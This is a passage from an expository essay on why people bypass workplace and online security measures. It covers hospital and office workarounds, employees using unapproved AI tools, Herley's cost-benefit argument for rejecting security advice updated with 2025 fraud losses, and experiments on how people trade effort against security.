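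Neither policy covered passwords for shared files. People sending a monthly report would protect it with whatever word came to mind, such as the name on a passing truck, and email the password to the recipient. Setting the password was often the last obstacle before a deadline, and they wanted to finish.

### Workarounds in hospitals

In hospitals, both a security measure and its workaround can harm patients. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015) interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, and spoke to 19 security experts, IT workers and IT executives. They shadowed clinicians at work, so their evidence doesn't depend entirely on what people were willing to report.

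Hospital staff have left passwords on sticky notes in medication rooms and taped a device's password to the device itself. Some emergency supply rooms had the lock code written on the door so that clinicians who forgot it could still get supplies. At one hospital, clinicians put Styrofoam cups over the sensors that logged them out when they walked away. At another, the most junior member of the medical team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard to prevent automatic logouts.

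Some controls took up a lot of working time. One clinic's dictation system logged a physician out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. The physician estimated that this used almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day. Other controls were impossible to comply with. A large city hospital required a doctor's digital thumbprint on death certificates, but the scanner could read only one doctor's thumbs, so that doctor signed all of them, including those for other doctors' patients.

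Staying logged in saves time but can endanger patients. In earlier research, Koppel documented physicians who ordered medication for the wrong patient because a colleague had left another patient's record open. Clinicians who see automatic logout only as an annoyance underestimate its value to their own work. A five-minute timeout may still be too short, but the risk to patients is a reason to speed up logins rather than leave every session open.

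Koppel and colleagues call workarounds the norm in healthcare, but they give no figures for how common each workaround is. They collected some examples from medical discussion lists and other publications, which tend to feature the most striking cases. The study is better evidence of the variety of workarounds than of their frequency.

### Are organisations complicit?

Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse argue that most organisations are complicit in breaches of their own policies, because they reward employees for productivity rather than security, fail to fix obstructive measures and rarely impose the sanctions they threaten. One of the three had studied a company that publicly declared that any breach of its main security rules was grounds for instant dismissal. Enforcing this would have meant dismissing half of its workforce every month. The study was unpublished, so readers could not check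 the estimate.

In interviews, some of the energy company's managers said it was common and acceptable for people joining a project to use someone else's login until they had their own. One participant in the 2014 analysis described a newcomer who used other people's logins for about four months and got his own access when he was about to leave. If his manager had enforced the rule against sharing logins, he would have been unable to do much of his job during that time.

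Complicity normally implies knowledge, but people in an organisation don't all know the same things. The line manager knows about the borrowed login and benefits from it, while senior managers and the security department may not know. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse call organisations "unwittingly complicit" where their policies and incentives conflict. Such organisations set high targets for both productivity and security and leave employees to resolve the conflict. Employees usually favour productivity, which is what their managers judge them on.

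Koppel and colleagues report that workarounds in hospitals mostly go unpunished and unnoticed, and that staff often teach them as correct practice. One health software vendor even gave users stickers for writing down their usernames and passwords and posting them on their monitors.

Weak enforcement may be a result of non-compliance as well as a cause. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse note that monitoring is expensive and that an organisation with widespread violations would have to discipline an unmanageable number of people. But the difficulty of enforcing the rules doesn't excuse a failure to fix the security measures. Eight of their participants felt that the concerns they reported went unnoticed. One had reported that a contractor's laptop still contained a director's files.

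### The limits of the interview studies

Most of this evidence is self-reported. Employees may have hidden violations despite assurances, which would make the figures too low. The figures could also be too high, because the researchers scheduled the first 120 people who answered an invitation to all staff in the company newsletter, and people annoyed by security had more reason to reply.

The counts also depend on how researchers classify answers. The 2013 article reports that half of employees shared passwords, while the 2014 article counts only 13 of 118 participants who used other people's accounts because access procedures were slow. Both figures may be correct, since the smaller one covers only one reason for borrowing an account. But anyone who cites "half" as the share of employees who shared passwords because of slow procedures is relying on one reading of the interviews.

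The energy company studies and the password diaries also come from the same group at University College London and involve few organisations. If the 2013 and 2014 articles use the same interviews, they do not independently confirm each other. Koppel and colleagues worked at American universities and observed similar behaviour in a very different workplace, so the London group's methods are unlikely to have produced the whole pattern.

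Another independent study supports the view that effort and disruption lead employees to bypass security measures. For *Unpacking security policy compliance*, Blythe, Coventry and Little (2015) interviewed 20 employees at a university and an industrial research group, using short stories about security incidents to make it easier to admit to bad practice. They describe a "productivity threshold", beyond which employees circumvent or disregard a measure. The burden varied greatly, from locking a screen, which took almost no effort but required a habit, to getting software through official channels, which interfered most with work. One employee had changed passwords every three months in a previous job, but had kept the same one for six and a half years because the new employer didn't require changes, despite knowing it ought to be changed.

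### Norms, beliefs and sanctions

A larger body of survey research treats effort as only one of several influences. Bulgurcu, Cavusoglu and Benbasat (2010), in *Information Security Policy Compliance*, surveyed 464 employees whose employers had a security policy. Employees were more likely to intend to comply if they had a favourable attitude to compliance, believed that people who mattered to them expected it, and felt able to do it. Their attitude depended on the perceived benefit of complying, the drawbacks of complying (including interference with work) and the drawbacks of not complying (including sanctions).

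These results are compatible with the interviews, because the model includes friction as one influence on attitudes. Norms and friction can also be hard to separate. If everybody in a team lends passwords, a newcomer will learn that colleagues expect it, but the team may have started lending them because access took four months. A later survey would show that norms predict behaviour, even if slow access created the norm. Comparing teams with similar norms but different waiting times would help to separate the two.

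Bulgurcu and colleagues' sample also included nobody who had rated their awareness of the policy at 1 or 2 on a 7-point scale, so their findings don't cover the employees most likely to break rules they had never heard of.

Evidence on sanctions is mixed. *IS Security Policy Violations* found that informal sanctions, such as disapproval from others, helped explain violations, as did moral beliefs and perceived benefits, but formal sanctions had no significant effect. In a survey of 207 employees at five large organisations in China, the perceived certainty, severity and speed of punishment also did not predict whether people intended to commit violations. But that survey asked about looking at payroll data without permission, taking product designs and selling confidential prices to competitors. People who do these things want something for themselves, and may respond to punishment differently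 from a nurse who shares a login to treat patients.

These surveys mostly measure intentions. Blythe and colleagues cite research in which intention accounted for only about a third of the variation in behaviour. They also object to treating compliance as a single behaviour, since confidence might affect how people choose passwords but not whether they install updates. Social pressure did not emerge as a theme in their interviews, but they interviewed only 20 people, too few to rule out its influence.

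A review for the UK's Cabinet Office described the wider evidence as inconsistent and poor. *Everyday Cyber Security in Organisations* (Ertan, Crossland et al., 2018) cites an earlier analysis of 29 quantitative studies that examined more than 60 variables related to security policies. With so many variables and so few measurements of behaviour, researchers can find support for most explanations. The surveys are good evidence that friction is not the only influence on compliance, but they don't establish how much each influence matters.

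### Unapproved AI tools in 2025 and 2026

Recent workplace surveys have focused on "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use at work without their employer's approval. Estimates of how common it is vary widely. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees that put between a fifth and a third of workers outside their IT department's control. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees, in which 59% used unapproved tools. These percentages are rough indications at best, because the surveys differed in their questions and respondents, and companies with products or advice to sell produced several of them.

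Employees' reasons for going around AI controls resemble those at the energy company. Dynamic Business reported a finding by the consultancy Gartner that 88% of employees with access to their company's AI tools also used personal ones for work, and did so to save time. These people had an approved alternative and found it slower or less useful. Many employees in Lenovo's survey, by contrast, had neither tools nor training from their employers. Others disagree with the rules. In a survey covered by TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*, two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools, and 72% thought they understood how to use AI in their jobs better than the teams that governed it.

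Senior staff appear especially willing to bypass restrictions. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved AI tools, compared with 59% of all respondents. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) describes another survey, in which top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls. This evidence supports the claim about complicity more directly than the older interviews in the energy company study, which revealed little about how top management itself behaved.

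Enforcement also seems to lag behind what executives say they want. Fortune (2026) reported that 78% of executives wanted to discipline the use of unapproved AI, but only 21% of workers said they had ever received a warning about AI policy. In the same report, 34% of workers didn't know which tools their employer had approved, which complicates any plan to punish offenders.

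## The argument that ignoring security advice is rational

Many of the employees who lent passwords or copied files to unencrypted drives knew the rule and had some idea of the risk, but wanted to save time. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that people who make this choice are often right. He wrote about ordinary internet users rather than employees, and about the advice that banks, websites and governments give them, such as choosing strong passwords or checking a site's address before logging in.

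The argument runs as follows.

1. Following security advice takes effort, and users' time is worth something.
2. The benefit of the advice cannot exceed the harm it prevents.
3. The expected harm from an attack is the victimisation rate, meaning the share of people who suffer it in a year, multiplied by the loss to each victim.
4. Banks absorb much of the money that online criminals steal, so users lose less than the total.
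5. Users are therefore right to decline advice that costs them more than it reduces their expected harm.

Declining a measure for this reason is called rational rejection. To state the condition exactly, let *p* be the victimisation rate, *H* the harm to a victim and Δ*p* the amount by which the advice lowers *p*. The advice is worth following only if

ΔCost < Δ*p* · *H*

where both sides are averages per user per year. According to Herley, security experts usually ask only whether advice reduces the risk at all, and nearly any advice does. His condition is much harder to meet. Advice cannot remove more risk than there is, so Δ*p* is never greater than *p*. If following the advice costs more than *p* · *H*, it would be a bad bargain even if it worked perfectly, because users would lose more to the advice than to the attack.

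### How much time the advice may take

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year, and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. Averaged over all users, that is 6 minutes a year, or about one second a day. Any advice against this attack that takes more than a second a day to follow uses more time than it could save.

For phishing, Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each victim again spends 10 hours on clean-up, the average loss is 2.22 minutes per user per year, which justifies 0.36 seconds of effort a day. Herley supposed that the advice halves the risk, but he left this factor out of the calculation. Including it reduces the justified effort to 0.18 seconds a day, which strengthens his argument.

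Checking web addresses takes longer than that. If it takes a minute a day, each user spends 365 minutes a year to avoid an average loss of 2.22 minutes, or 164 times as much. If checking halves the risk, it takes 329 times as much time as it saves. Herley also made the comparison in money, valuing time at $14.50 an hour, twice the US minimum wage, and counting 180 million American adults online. A minute a day then costs $15.9 billion a year, against $96 million for the time that phishing victims spend clearing up.

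The minute a day is an assumption. Someone who glances at the address bar a few times a day might need only five seconds a day. That still adds up to about 30 minutes a year, or 14 times the clean-up time, so the conclusion holds even if the assumed minute is much too high.

These sums leave out stolen money, which Herley treated separately. He and a colleague, Dinei Florêncio, had estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user. Even if users bore all of that loss and the advice stopped every attack, the advice would be worth less than three minutes of each user's time a year, valued at the minimum wage.

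### Passwords, addresses and certificates in 2009

Herley applied the argument to three kinds of advice, as they stood in 2009.

Websites commonly told users to choose long passwords with digits and symbols, avoid dictionary words, change them often, and never write them down, share them or use them on more than one site. The average user had 25 accounts but only 6.5 passwords, so following the rule on reuse would almost quadruple the number to remember. Herley thought the benefits were small. A six-digit PIN is enough for a site that locks an account after a few wrong guesses, and a strong password doesn't help if the user types it into a fake site or a program records their keystrokes. Standards bodies have since withdrawn some of these rules.

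Advice on web addresses had to become more complicated as attackers adapted. Early phishing sites often had numeric addresses, which were easy to warn people about. Attackers then used misspellings, such as the digit 1 in place of the letter l in PayPal, and later put a bank's real address at the start of a longer address they controlled. To detect this, users would have to learn which part of an address shows who controls the site. They would also need to know the exceptions, since Bank of Ireland's online banking address did not contain the bank's name.

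The third case was certificate warnings. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the site named in the address, and the browser warns the user if the certificate has expired or doesn't match. Herley found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. Phishing sites hardly ever used certificates, so almost all the warnings people saw came from legitimate sites with badly maintained certificates. Most web pages were unencrypted at the time and had no certificate to check.

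Only the phishing case includes a victimisation rate. Herley acknowledged that nobody knew how many accounts attackers had broken into because of weak or reused passwords. He tried to set an upper limit using PayPal, whose head of information security had put total fraud at 0.41%. Herley applied a rate of 0.49% to PayPal's revenue and got $8.8 million, or about 13 cents for each of its 70 million users. The two rates don't match, and payment companies usually state fraud as a share of the money they handle, which is far more than their revenue. If PayPal did so here, Herley's limit is much too low.

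Herley showed that nobody had demonstrated a benefit from password advice greater than its cost, which is weaker than showing that users were right to refuse it. He later made the weaker claim himself in *A fresh perspective on internet security* (2011), where he said that strong passwords have both benefits and costs and that it was unclear which were greater. In Dark Reading's *End Users Buck Security Advice For Economic Reasons*, he contrasted password advice with warnings against drink-driving, which rest on accident data.

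### The phishing sum with 2025 losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2025, with losses of $215.8 million. That is 3.6 times Herley's figure for phishing, but the two are not directly comparable, because he estimated all losses and the FBI counts only reported losses.

A 2017 government survey found that only about 14% of fraud victims went to law enforcement, so the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy 2* multiplies the losses reported to the FBI by 7.1. Applying that multiplier to phishing gives losses of about $1.5 billion.

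The FBI's category is also narrow. Each complaint gets only one crime type, so a fraud that began with a phishing message may be counted under another type. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has a wider measure that covers imposter scams, in which a criminal pretends to be, for example, a bank or a government agency. People reported losing $3.5 billion to these scams in 2025 (FTC, 2026).

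The table uses Herley's figures of 180 million users and $14.50 an hour so that only the losses change. More Americans are online now, so a current user count would make the loss per user somewhat smaller.

| Measure of loss | Total per year | Loss per user | Effort justified per day | Cost of a minute a day, relative to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, Herley's 2009 figure | $60 million | $0.33 | 0.2 seconds | 265 times |
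| Phishing reported to the FBI, 2025 | $216 million | $1.20 | 0.8 seconds | 74 times |
| The same, multiplied by 7.1 | $1.5 billion | $8.51 | 5.8 seconds | 10 times |
| Imposter scams reported to the FTC, 2025 | $3.5 billion | $19.44 | 13 seconds | 4.5 times |
| All internet crime reported to the FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | $116 | 79 seconds | 0.8 times |

The time spent checking addresses for a minute a day is still worth more than the losses from phishing on either 2025 measure, and more than the reported losses from imposter scams. But the margin is much smaller than in 2009, and a habit that takes five seconds a day might now be worthwhile if it prevented nearly all phishing losses. The last row is not a fair test of address checking, because it includes $8.6 billion of investment fraud, and checking an address does little when the victim trusts the person behind the site. But it suggests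 that a minute a day of security effort would no longer be absurd if it worked against most kinds of internet crime.

Underreporting makes all these figures uncertain. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that the FTC's estimate of the true cost of fraud in 2024 went as high as $195.9 billion. For Americans aged 60 and over, the FTC's estimates for 2025 range from a little over $13 billion to $119.5 billion. In a report covered by Novak (2026) in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, the FTC warned that the scale of underreporting "is not well understood". Because the highest estimate for older Americans is about nine times the lowest, whether the same advice is worth following could depend on where the true losses fall in that range.

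The official figures don't provide a new victimisation rate either, because some people complain about phishing messages that cost them nothing and many victims never complain. *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (Strozniak, 2026) reports that phishing complaints fell from nearly 300,000 in 2023 to 193,000 in 2024, but this could mean fewer attacks, fewer reports or a change in how people describe the attacks.

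Herley's claim that users mainly risk losing time rather than money looks doubtful now. The average loss per phishing complaint in 2025 was about $1,130, which equals 78 hours at the wage he uses, compared with 10 hours of clean-up. People who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain, so the typical victim may lose less.

### Who pays for stolen money

Herley argued that users had little money at stake because banks refunded what was stolen. A US rule, Regulation E, limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if they reported it within two days of discovering it. Carelessness didn't raise the limit, even if the customer had written the PIN on the card. Several banks promised to refund everything. If the bank pays in full, advice that prevents a theft saves the customer only the time it would take to sort the theft out.

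This protection is for transfers the customer did not authorise, but in many impersonation scams the victim makes the payment. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) describes criminals who claim that a person's savings are in danger and tell them to transfer the money, post cash or pay it into a cryptocurrency machine. The Wells Fargo guarantee Herley quoted covered money removed by someone the customer had not authorised, so it would not obviously help these victims. Across all types of fraud in 2025, people reported the largest total losses through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency.

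His assumption about refunds is therefore reasonable for stolen passwords but much weaker for scams in which victims send the money themselves. Banks may also recover the money they refund through higher charges, in which case customers as a group pay for fraud even though no single customer can lower those charges by being careful.

### Harm may be low because people take care

Security writer Bruce Schneier endorsed the paper in a blog post, *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice* (Schneier, 2009). In the comments, a reader called RH objected that if nobody taught people to check addresses, phishing would become more profitable and more common. The observed victimisation rate reflects the care people already take, so it may greatly understate what would happen if they stopped. It would be the same mistake to conclude that a vaccine is unnecessary because hardly anyone catches the disease.

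The objection matters to a bank or government deciding whether to give the advice at all, but it doesn't affect a single user's decision. One person who stops checking addresses won't make phishing more profitable, so that person is right to use the current rate.

Even then, the effect would have to be very large. If recovering takes a victim 10 hours, a minute a day is worth spending only if it saves 61% of users from becoming victims each year. If each victim also loses $1,130 that nobody refunds, the figure falls to about 7%, still roughly 19 times the rate Herley used. For passwords, he could also reply that most people ignored the advice on strength and reuse without apparent ill effect, so widespread compliance can't explain the low harm.

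The objection is more convincing for certificate warnings. Herley himself explained that attackers avoided certificates because a faulty one would trigger a warning. If so, the warnings deterred some attacks, and counting only the users they rescued would miss this benefit. He accepted that a 100% false-alarm rate did not mean browsers could do without certificates. But the deterrent may depend on some users heeding the warnings, and his calculation for the individual user leaves out that effect.

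### Worst cases and averages

Herley accused security experts of describing the worst that could happen when users care about what happens on average. If a fraction *p* of users become victims, the average harm to a victim is 1/*p* times the average harm per user. For phishing, with *p* at 0.37%, someone who hears only about victims could overestimate the value of the advice by a factor of 270.

But an average can also hide losses that ruin people. According to Inland News Today, only 6% of older fraud victims reported losing $100,000 or more in 2025, but they accounted for 70% of the money that older people reported losing. The number of such reports rose from 1,136 in 2020 to 6,769. Somebody who loses their retirement savings is worse off than any of a thousand people who each lose a hundred dollars, even if the totals are equal.

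Economists deal with this by assuming that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they have. In an invented example, a person with $110,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing $100,000 to fraud, an expected loss of $10 a year. Under the common assumption that the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to a person's wealth, they should be willing to pay about $26 a year to remove the risk. At Herley's wage, the effort they should accept rises from about 7 seconds a day to 18. Fear of ruin can therefore justify more effort than the average loss alone, but in this example only about 2.6 times as much, which isn't enough to justify advice that costs 74 or 164 times the harm.

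Insurance may be a better response to rare, large losses than daily effort. In *Rational Ignorance*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Chandler complained that Herley considered only ways of preventing attacks. He suggested that people could insure themselves against phishing for perhaps a dollar a year, or that antivirus companies could include the cover in their subscriptions. Herley replied in the comments that pooling the risk was promising. Chandler's price was a guess from 2009, when losses were much lower. Insurance would also have to cover payments that victims made themselves, which are harder to verify.

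### Private and social rationality

A decision can be sensible for the person who makes it but bad for society as a whole. Herley's argument depends on both points of view, but he did not always separate them. His claim that users gain nothing from avoiding a theft the bank will refund concerns what is rational for an individual, while his comparison of the total time of 180 million people with all phishing losses, including those of banks, concerns society as a whole.

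The word "externalities" in his title adds to the confusion. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides. When a website tells its users to change their passwords, the users spend the time and the website doesn't, so their effort is an externality of the website's decision. Herley compared advice-givers to villagers whose animals overgraze a common pasture, since each of them takes a little of the user's time and none has a reason to stop. In his view, these demands had already exhausted users' compliance budgets. But the effort is not an externality of the user's own decision about whether to follow the advice, because it falls on the user.

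Ignoring security advice can also harm other people, which makes that harm an externality of the user's decision. Patrick Sweeney, commenting on Shostack + Friends Blog, pointed out that attackers collect compromised computers and use them to attack other systems. Suppose installing updates takes 30 minutes a year, saves the owner 10 minutes of expected trouble and saves other people 40. The owner has good reason to refuse, but each refusal wastes 20 minutes overall. Herley's social calculation doesn't include this kind of harm. It also omits some of the banks' costs, such as damage to their reputation and customers' fear of banking online, although he lists these elsewhere in the paper.

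His phishing result can hold despite some omissions. A minute a day cost 265 times the stolen money in 2009, so including harm to others would have reversed the result only if that harm were enormous. The omitted benefits could easily change the answer for software updates, which can take little effort and also protect other people's computers.

Liability rules can bring private and social interests closer together. Chandler said that British banks did little about cash machine fraud while customers had to bear the losses, and that fraud fell after the law made the banks responsible. The change made the party best able to improve the system pay for its failures. Telling customers to be more careful would have required more effort from them without giving the banks a reason to act.

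### Employees and employers

At work, employees make the effort that security requires, but the organisation usually bears the loss when it fails. In what the FBI calls business email compromise, criminals take over or imitate email accounts and other channels to redirect payments. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about these scams in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. An employee who pays a fake invoice may get into trouble but does not normally have to repay the money.

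If 100 employees at a company each spend a minute every working day checking payment requests, the checks take 400 hours over a year of 240 working days, or $5,800 at Herley's wage. The company gains if the checks prevent one average loss every 21 years. But an employee who risks only some embarrassment may find them a waste of time, especially with a deadline approaching, so skipping them can be rational for the employee even when it is a mistake for the company.

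Employers that reward productivity rather than security make the difference larger, but the IT department may face the opposite incentive. One of Schneier's readers, kangaroo, noted that IT departments suffer when there is a break-in but are barely affected by the time other staff spend on passwords and firewalls. Such a department will tend to demand too much security, while employees provide too little. An employer that considered both break-ins and staff time would compare the total cost with the total benefit, and penalties for employees don't change that comparison. If a rule wastes $20,000 of working time to prevent $10,000 of fraud, as another reader put it, punishing people who break it only adds to the expense.

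### What a second is worth

Herley valued all time at $14.50 an hour, whether it came in single seconds or long blocks. This may exaggerate the cost of the advice, because nobody can do paid work in a spare second. A daily glance at the address bar may cost a user practically nothing, while ten hours on the phone to a bank could mean missing work.

The figure of 164 compares time with time, so it does not depend on the wage, but it assumes that scattered seconds are as valuable as whole hours. If they are worth only a tenth as much, the figure drops to about 16. It would have to drop by another factor of 16 for the advice to break even.

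A short interruption can also do more harm than the lost time alone. Herley described a spam campaign of 350 million messages that earned $2,731 in sales, and calculated that recipients would waste $28,188 worth of time if 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds. Chandler objected that this calculation leaves out the disruption to people's attention, which lasts much longer than two seconds. The US government employee who forgot a message while fetching a login token had the same problem. A second of security effort can therefore be worth more or less than a second's wage, depending on what it interrupts.

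### What Herley does not claim

The argument is less hostile to security than the title suggests. Herley wrote that much of the advice, perhaps most of it, is beneficial, and that strong passwords are better than weak ones. He objected that experts counted these benefits but treated users' time as free. In a note at the end of the paper, he told readers not to take it as encouragement to ignore security policies or advice.

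Herley wrote of an implicit calculation, but he did not show that people weigh costs and benefits before deciding. Users could reach the right answer through habit or laziness, and it would take experiments to find out whether individuals respond to costs and benefits in this way. His claim that users understand actual risks better than the experts do goes further than his evidence. If nobody knows how often a weak password leads to a stolen account, users don't know either. At most, they know that it has rarely happened to them or to people they have heard about.

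Herley thought security advice could pass his test if the people who write it set priorities, dropped what no longer helped and found out how often each attack succeeds. He also recommended directing education at the people most at risk, and cited PhishGuru, which teaches people about phishing after they respond to a fake phishing message. If all the victims come from an identifiable tenth of users, advice given only to that tenth can take ten times as long per person and still break even.

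### Costing authentication advice

Herley worked through a few examples but had no reliable measure of the benefit for most of them. In *Costs and benefits of authentication advice*, Murray and Malone (2019) developed a more systematic method for examining advice. They collected 276 pieces of advice about passwords and logging in from 21 sources and grouped them into 78 statements, such as "change your password regularly". Organisations often disagreed, and 41% of the recommendations contradicted advice from another source.

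For each statement, Murray and Malone recorded costs in nine categories. Three fall on organisations: staff time, computing power and other resources. Six fall on users, including time, having to think of a new password and the risk of forgetting one. They marked each cost as major or minor, and as occurring once, at every login or periodically. This improves on a single figure for time, because a rule that takes five minutes once is much less of a burden than one that takes five minutes every month.

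They treated benefits as changes in the likelihood of 11 types of attack, from physical theft to phishing. Some advice makes one attack less likely but another more likely. For instance, asking for a code from the user's phone protects against phishing but gives thieves more reason to steal the phone.

Murray and Malone applied the method to limits on password guesses, which eight sources recommended. These limits make it harder for an attacker to guess a password online. The organisation has to set them up, which Murray and Malone counted as a major cost, and needs slightly more computing power. Users face a minor cost that can arise at any login, because they may lock themselves out. They cite an earlier finding that 31% of users were unfairly locked out when the limit was three attempts, but only 10% when it was ten. A higher limit could therefore lock out fewer users while still stopping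 an attacker who needs thousands of guesses.

The researchers identified 114 costs to users and 91 to organisations. Many of the organisations' costs were small amounts of computing power, and when these were excluded, the burden fell much more heavily on users. This supports Herley's complaint that those who issue advice leave the effort to others. Only 13 of the 276 recommendations supported advice that made logging in easier.

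The method gave clear results for some of the advice. Encrypting the files in which a company stores passwords protects against three types of attack and takes very little effort from users. Limiting the maximum length of a password inconveniences users and makes guessing easier. To test the method, Murray and Malone added a 79th statement, a ban on pasting passwords into login forms, which security experts already considered useless. The method correctly classed it as bad advice.

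For most statements, however, they could not tell whether the benefits outweighed the costs. Multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a code or a device, had the highest costs for users but helped against phishing and online guessing, which are both common. The method does not weight attacks by how often they occur or costs by how much they matter, so it cannot settle such a case. Counting the types of attack a measure prevents can mislead, since stopping one common attack may be worth more than stopping three rare ones.

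Murray and Malone's categories and Herley's condition fit together. If *k* stands for each type of attack, a measure is worthwhile when

ΔCost < Σ Δ*p*ₖ · *H*ₖ

where the sum runs over all the attacks it affects, and Δ*p*ₖ is negative for any attack it makes more likely. Costs and harms can be calculated separately for users, organisations and third parties, which shows whether a measure is bad for everyone or only for the person who has to carry it out. Filling in the formula would require a victimisation rate and an average loss for each attack, and the official statistics don't yet provide either reliably, even for phishing.

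## Calculated refusal, misjudgement and habituation

An economist can use Herley's condition to work out whether a security measure is worth a person's effort, but not why anyone skipped it. Someone who dismisses a warning may have weighed it and decided not to follow it, weighed it wrongly, or not looked at it at all, and the click is the same in each case.

Suppose a buyer, an accountant and a receptionist at one company each open a supplier's website, and the browser warns that it cannot confirm the site's identity. The buyer reads the warning, sees that the certificate expired yesterday, and continues because the price list is public and needs no password. The accountant also reads the warning, but believes antivirus software would block any fake site, and logs in to pay an invoice. The receptionist has seen this warning dozens of times and dismisses it without reading it.

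The buyer has made a calculated refusal, the accountant has misjudged the risk, and the receptionist is habituated. Suppose the next day's warning has the same layout, but the text is now about a certificate that belongs to a different company. The buyer stops. The accountant continues, and would stop only after learning that antivirus software can miss a fake site. The receptionist also continues because they haven't noticed that the text is new, though they may know what such a warning means.

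### Choices about a simulated bank account

In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (2018), Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson used a simulated bank account to test whether people make the calculation that Herley attributed to them. They recruited 150 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers logged in once a day for five days and kept the money left in the account, up to $5. Some started with $5 and lost it if they missed a day. Others started with $1 and earned another dollar with each daily login.

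At sign-up, participants learned their risk of having their account emptied by a "hack", which was 1%, 20% or 50%. The site then offered them two-factor authentication, with a code sent to their phone at each login, and showed whether it would prevent 50% or 90% of hacks. Participants knew that a program picked the victims at random and no real hackers were involved.

The researchers measured cost as the time people spent on the two-factor screens, valued at $4.97 an hour, their estimate of Mechanical Turk workers' earnings. They assumed the cost would have been twice the average for people who declined the codes. They calculated the benefit by multiplying the stated risk of a hack by the share of hacks prevented and by $5. At a 1% risk and 50% protection, the codes were worth 2.5 cents, or 18 seconds of a worker's time. At a 50% risk and 90% protection, they were worth $2.25, or 27 minutes.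 Accepting the codes was never the better choice at the lowest risk but always was at the highest.

Of the 125 people who finished the first round, 48% made the better choice. In a second round, with newly assigned risks, 58% of 107 people did. Choosing at random would be right half the time, so these totals are poor evidence that people calculate.

In the first round, only 33% chose correctly at the lowest risk. The other two-thirds accepted codes that were not worth their time, the opposite of the mistake security departments usually complain about. At the highest risk, 63% correctly accepted the codes, so acceptance was about the same at both extremes. By the second round it was 54% at the lowest risk and 75% at the highest, so people had begun to respond to the risk, perhaps because they now knew how long logging in took.

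Some of the apparent overprotection may have been sensible. The program that picked victims ran every evening, but Redmiles and colleagues counted the stated risk only once. A participant who expected to face a 1% risk every night would have put the total at nearly 5%, and it would then have been worth spending up to 160 seconds on the codes.

Participants showed two biases. People who started with $5 had 2.3 times the odds of accepting the codes as people who had to earn it, although both groups could finish with the same amount. Economists call this an endowment effect: people work harder to keep what they have than to gain something of equal value. Participants also tended to repeat their first choice, which the researchers call anchoring. The first-round choice alone explained about 35% of the variation in second-round choices. Adding login times raised this to 52%, and adding the new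 risks and conditions raised it to 61%. Because the risks had changed, some people who repeated their choice were ignoring information that should have altered it. Repeating a choice can also be reasonable, since a person who hates waiting for codes will still hate it a week later.

The site in this experiment showed participants the risk, the protection and the amount at stake, which hardly anybody knows outside the laboratory. If people choose so unevenly even with these numbers, many of the refusals that Herley considered correct probably did not come from calculation. Price does matter to some extent. Redmiles and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 43% of participants were willing to run an unknown program on their computers for a dollar. But a person who accepts the dollar may have judged the danger correctly or may be unaware of it.

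### Waiting for a security scan

People's willingness to accept friction can depend on what they think it achieves. In *Please Continue to Hold*, Egelman, Molnar and colleagues, including Herley, tested this in 2010 with 800 Mechanical Turk workers. For 11 cents, participants counted how often "said" appeared in ten pages of James Joyce's *Ulysses*, using a document viewer with no search function. They could cheat by submitting a number before seeing all the pages.

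Everybody waited ten seconds for the document to open. The control group then read without interruption, while the other seven groups waited another ten seconds at each new page, or about a minute and a half in all. These groups differed in what the researchers told them beforehand and in the label on the progress bar.

| Information before the task | Label during the delay | People | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
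| None | No further delay | 119 | 12.6% |
| None | Loading | 91 | 26.4% |
| None | Performing security scan | 87 | 28.7% |
| Documents can carry viruses, and the viewer scans for them | Performing security scan | 103 | 17.5% |
| None | Adjusting document width | 88 | 29.5% |
| The viewer resizes documents | Adjusting document width | 100 | 27.0% |
| Documents can carry viruses, and the viewer scans for them | Adjusting document width | 104 | 24.0% |
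| None | Downloading | 108 | 26.9% |

The delay roughly doubled cheating unless people knew about the threat and could see that the delay dealt with it. Mentioning security on the progress bar made no difference by itself, and a warning about viruses helped little when the label gave another reason for the wait.

The effect of the explanation is less certain than it appears in the table. A simple comparison of the two groups that waited for a "security scan" gives a *p*-value of about 0.065, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The difference between the explained group and the other six delayed groups combined is statistically significant, but only narrowly. Egelman and colleagues found no significant difference between the explained group and the control group, but this does not prove that the explanation removed the whole effect of the delay.

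Some people left without submitting an answer. The researchers found 55 such cases among the first four groups in the server logs, but could not tell which group each case came from. The paper's abstract claims that people were more likely to "cheat or abandon the task" without a good explanation, but the data support this only for cheating.

In a later survey, the group given the explanation rated the viewer's speed at 3.65 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.71 from people who saw only the vague security label. The control group rated it 4.38. The explanation apparently made people more willing to wait without making the wait feel shorter. In terms of the compliance budget, the perceived effort stayed the same and the amount of effort people would accept went up.

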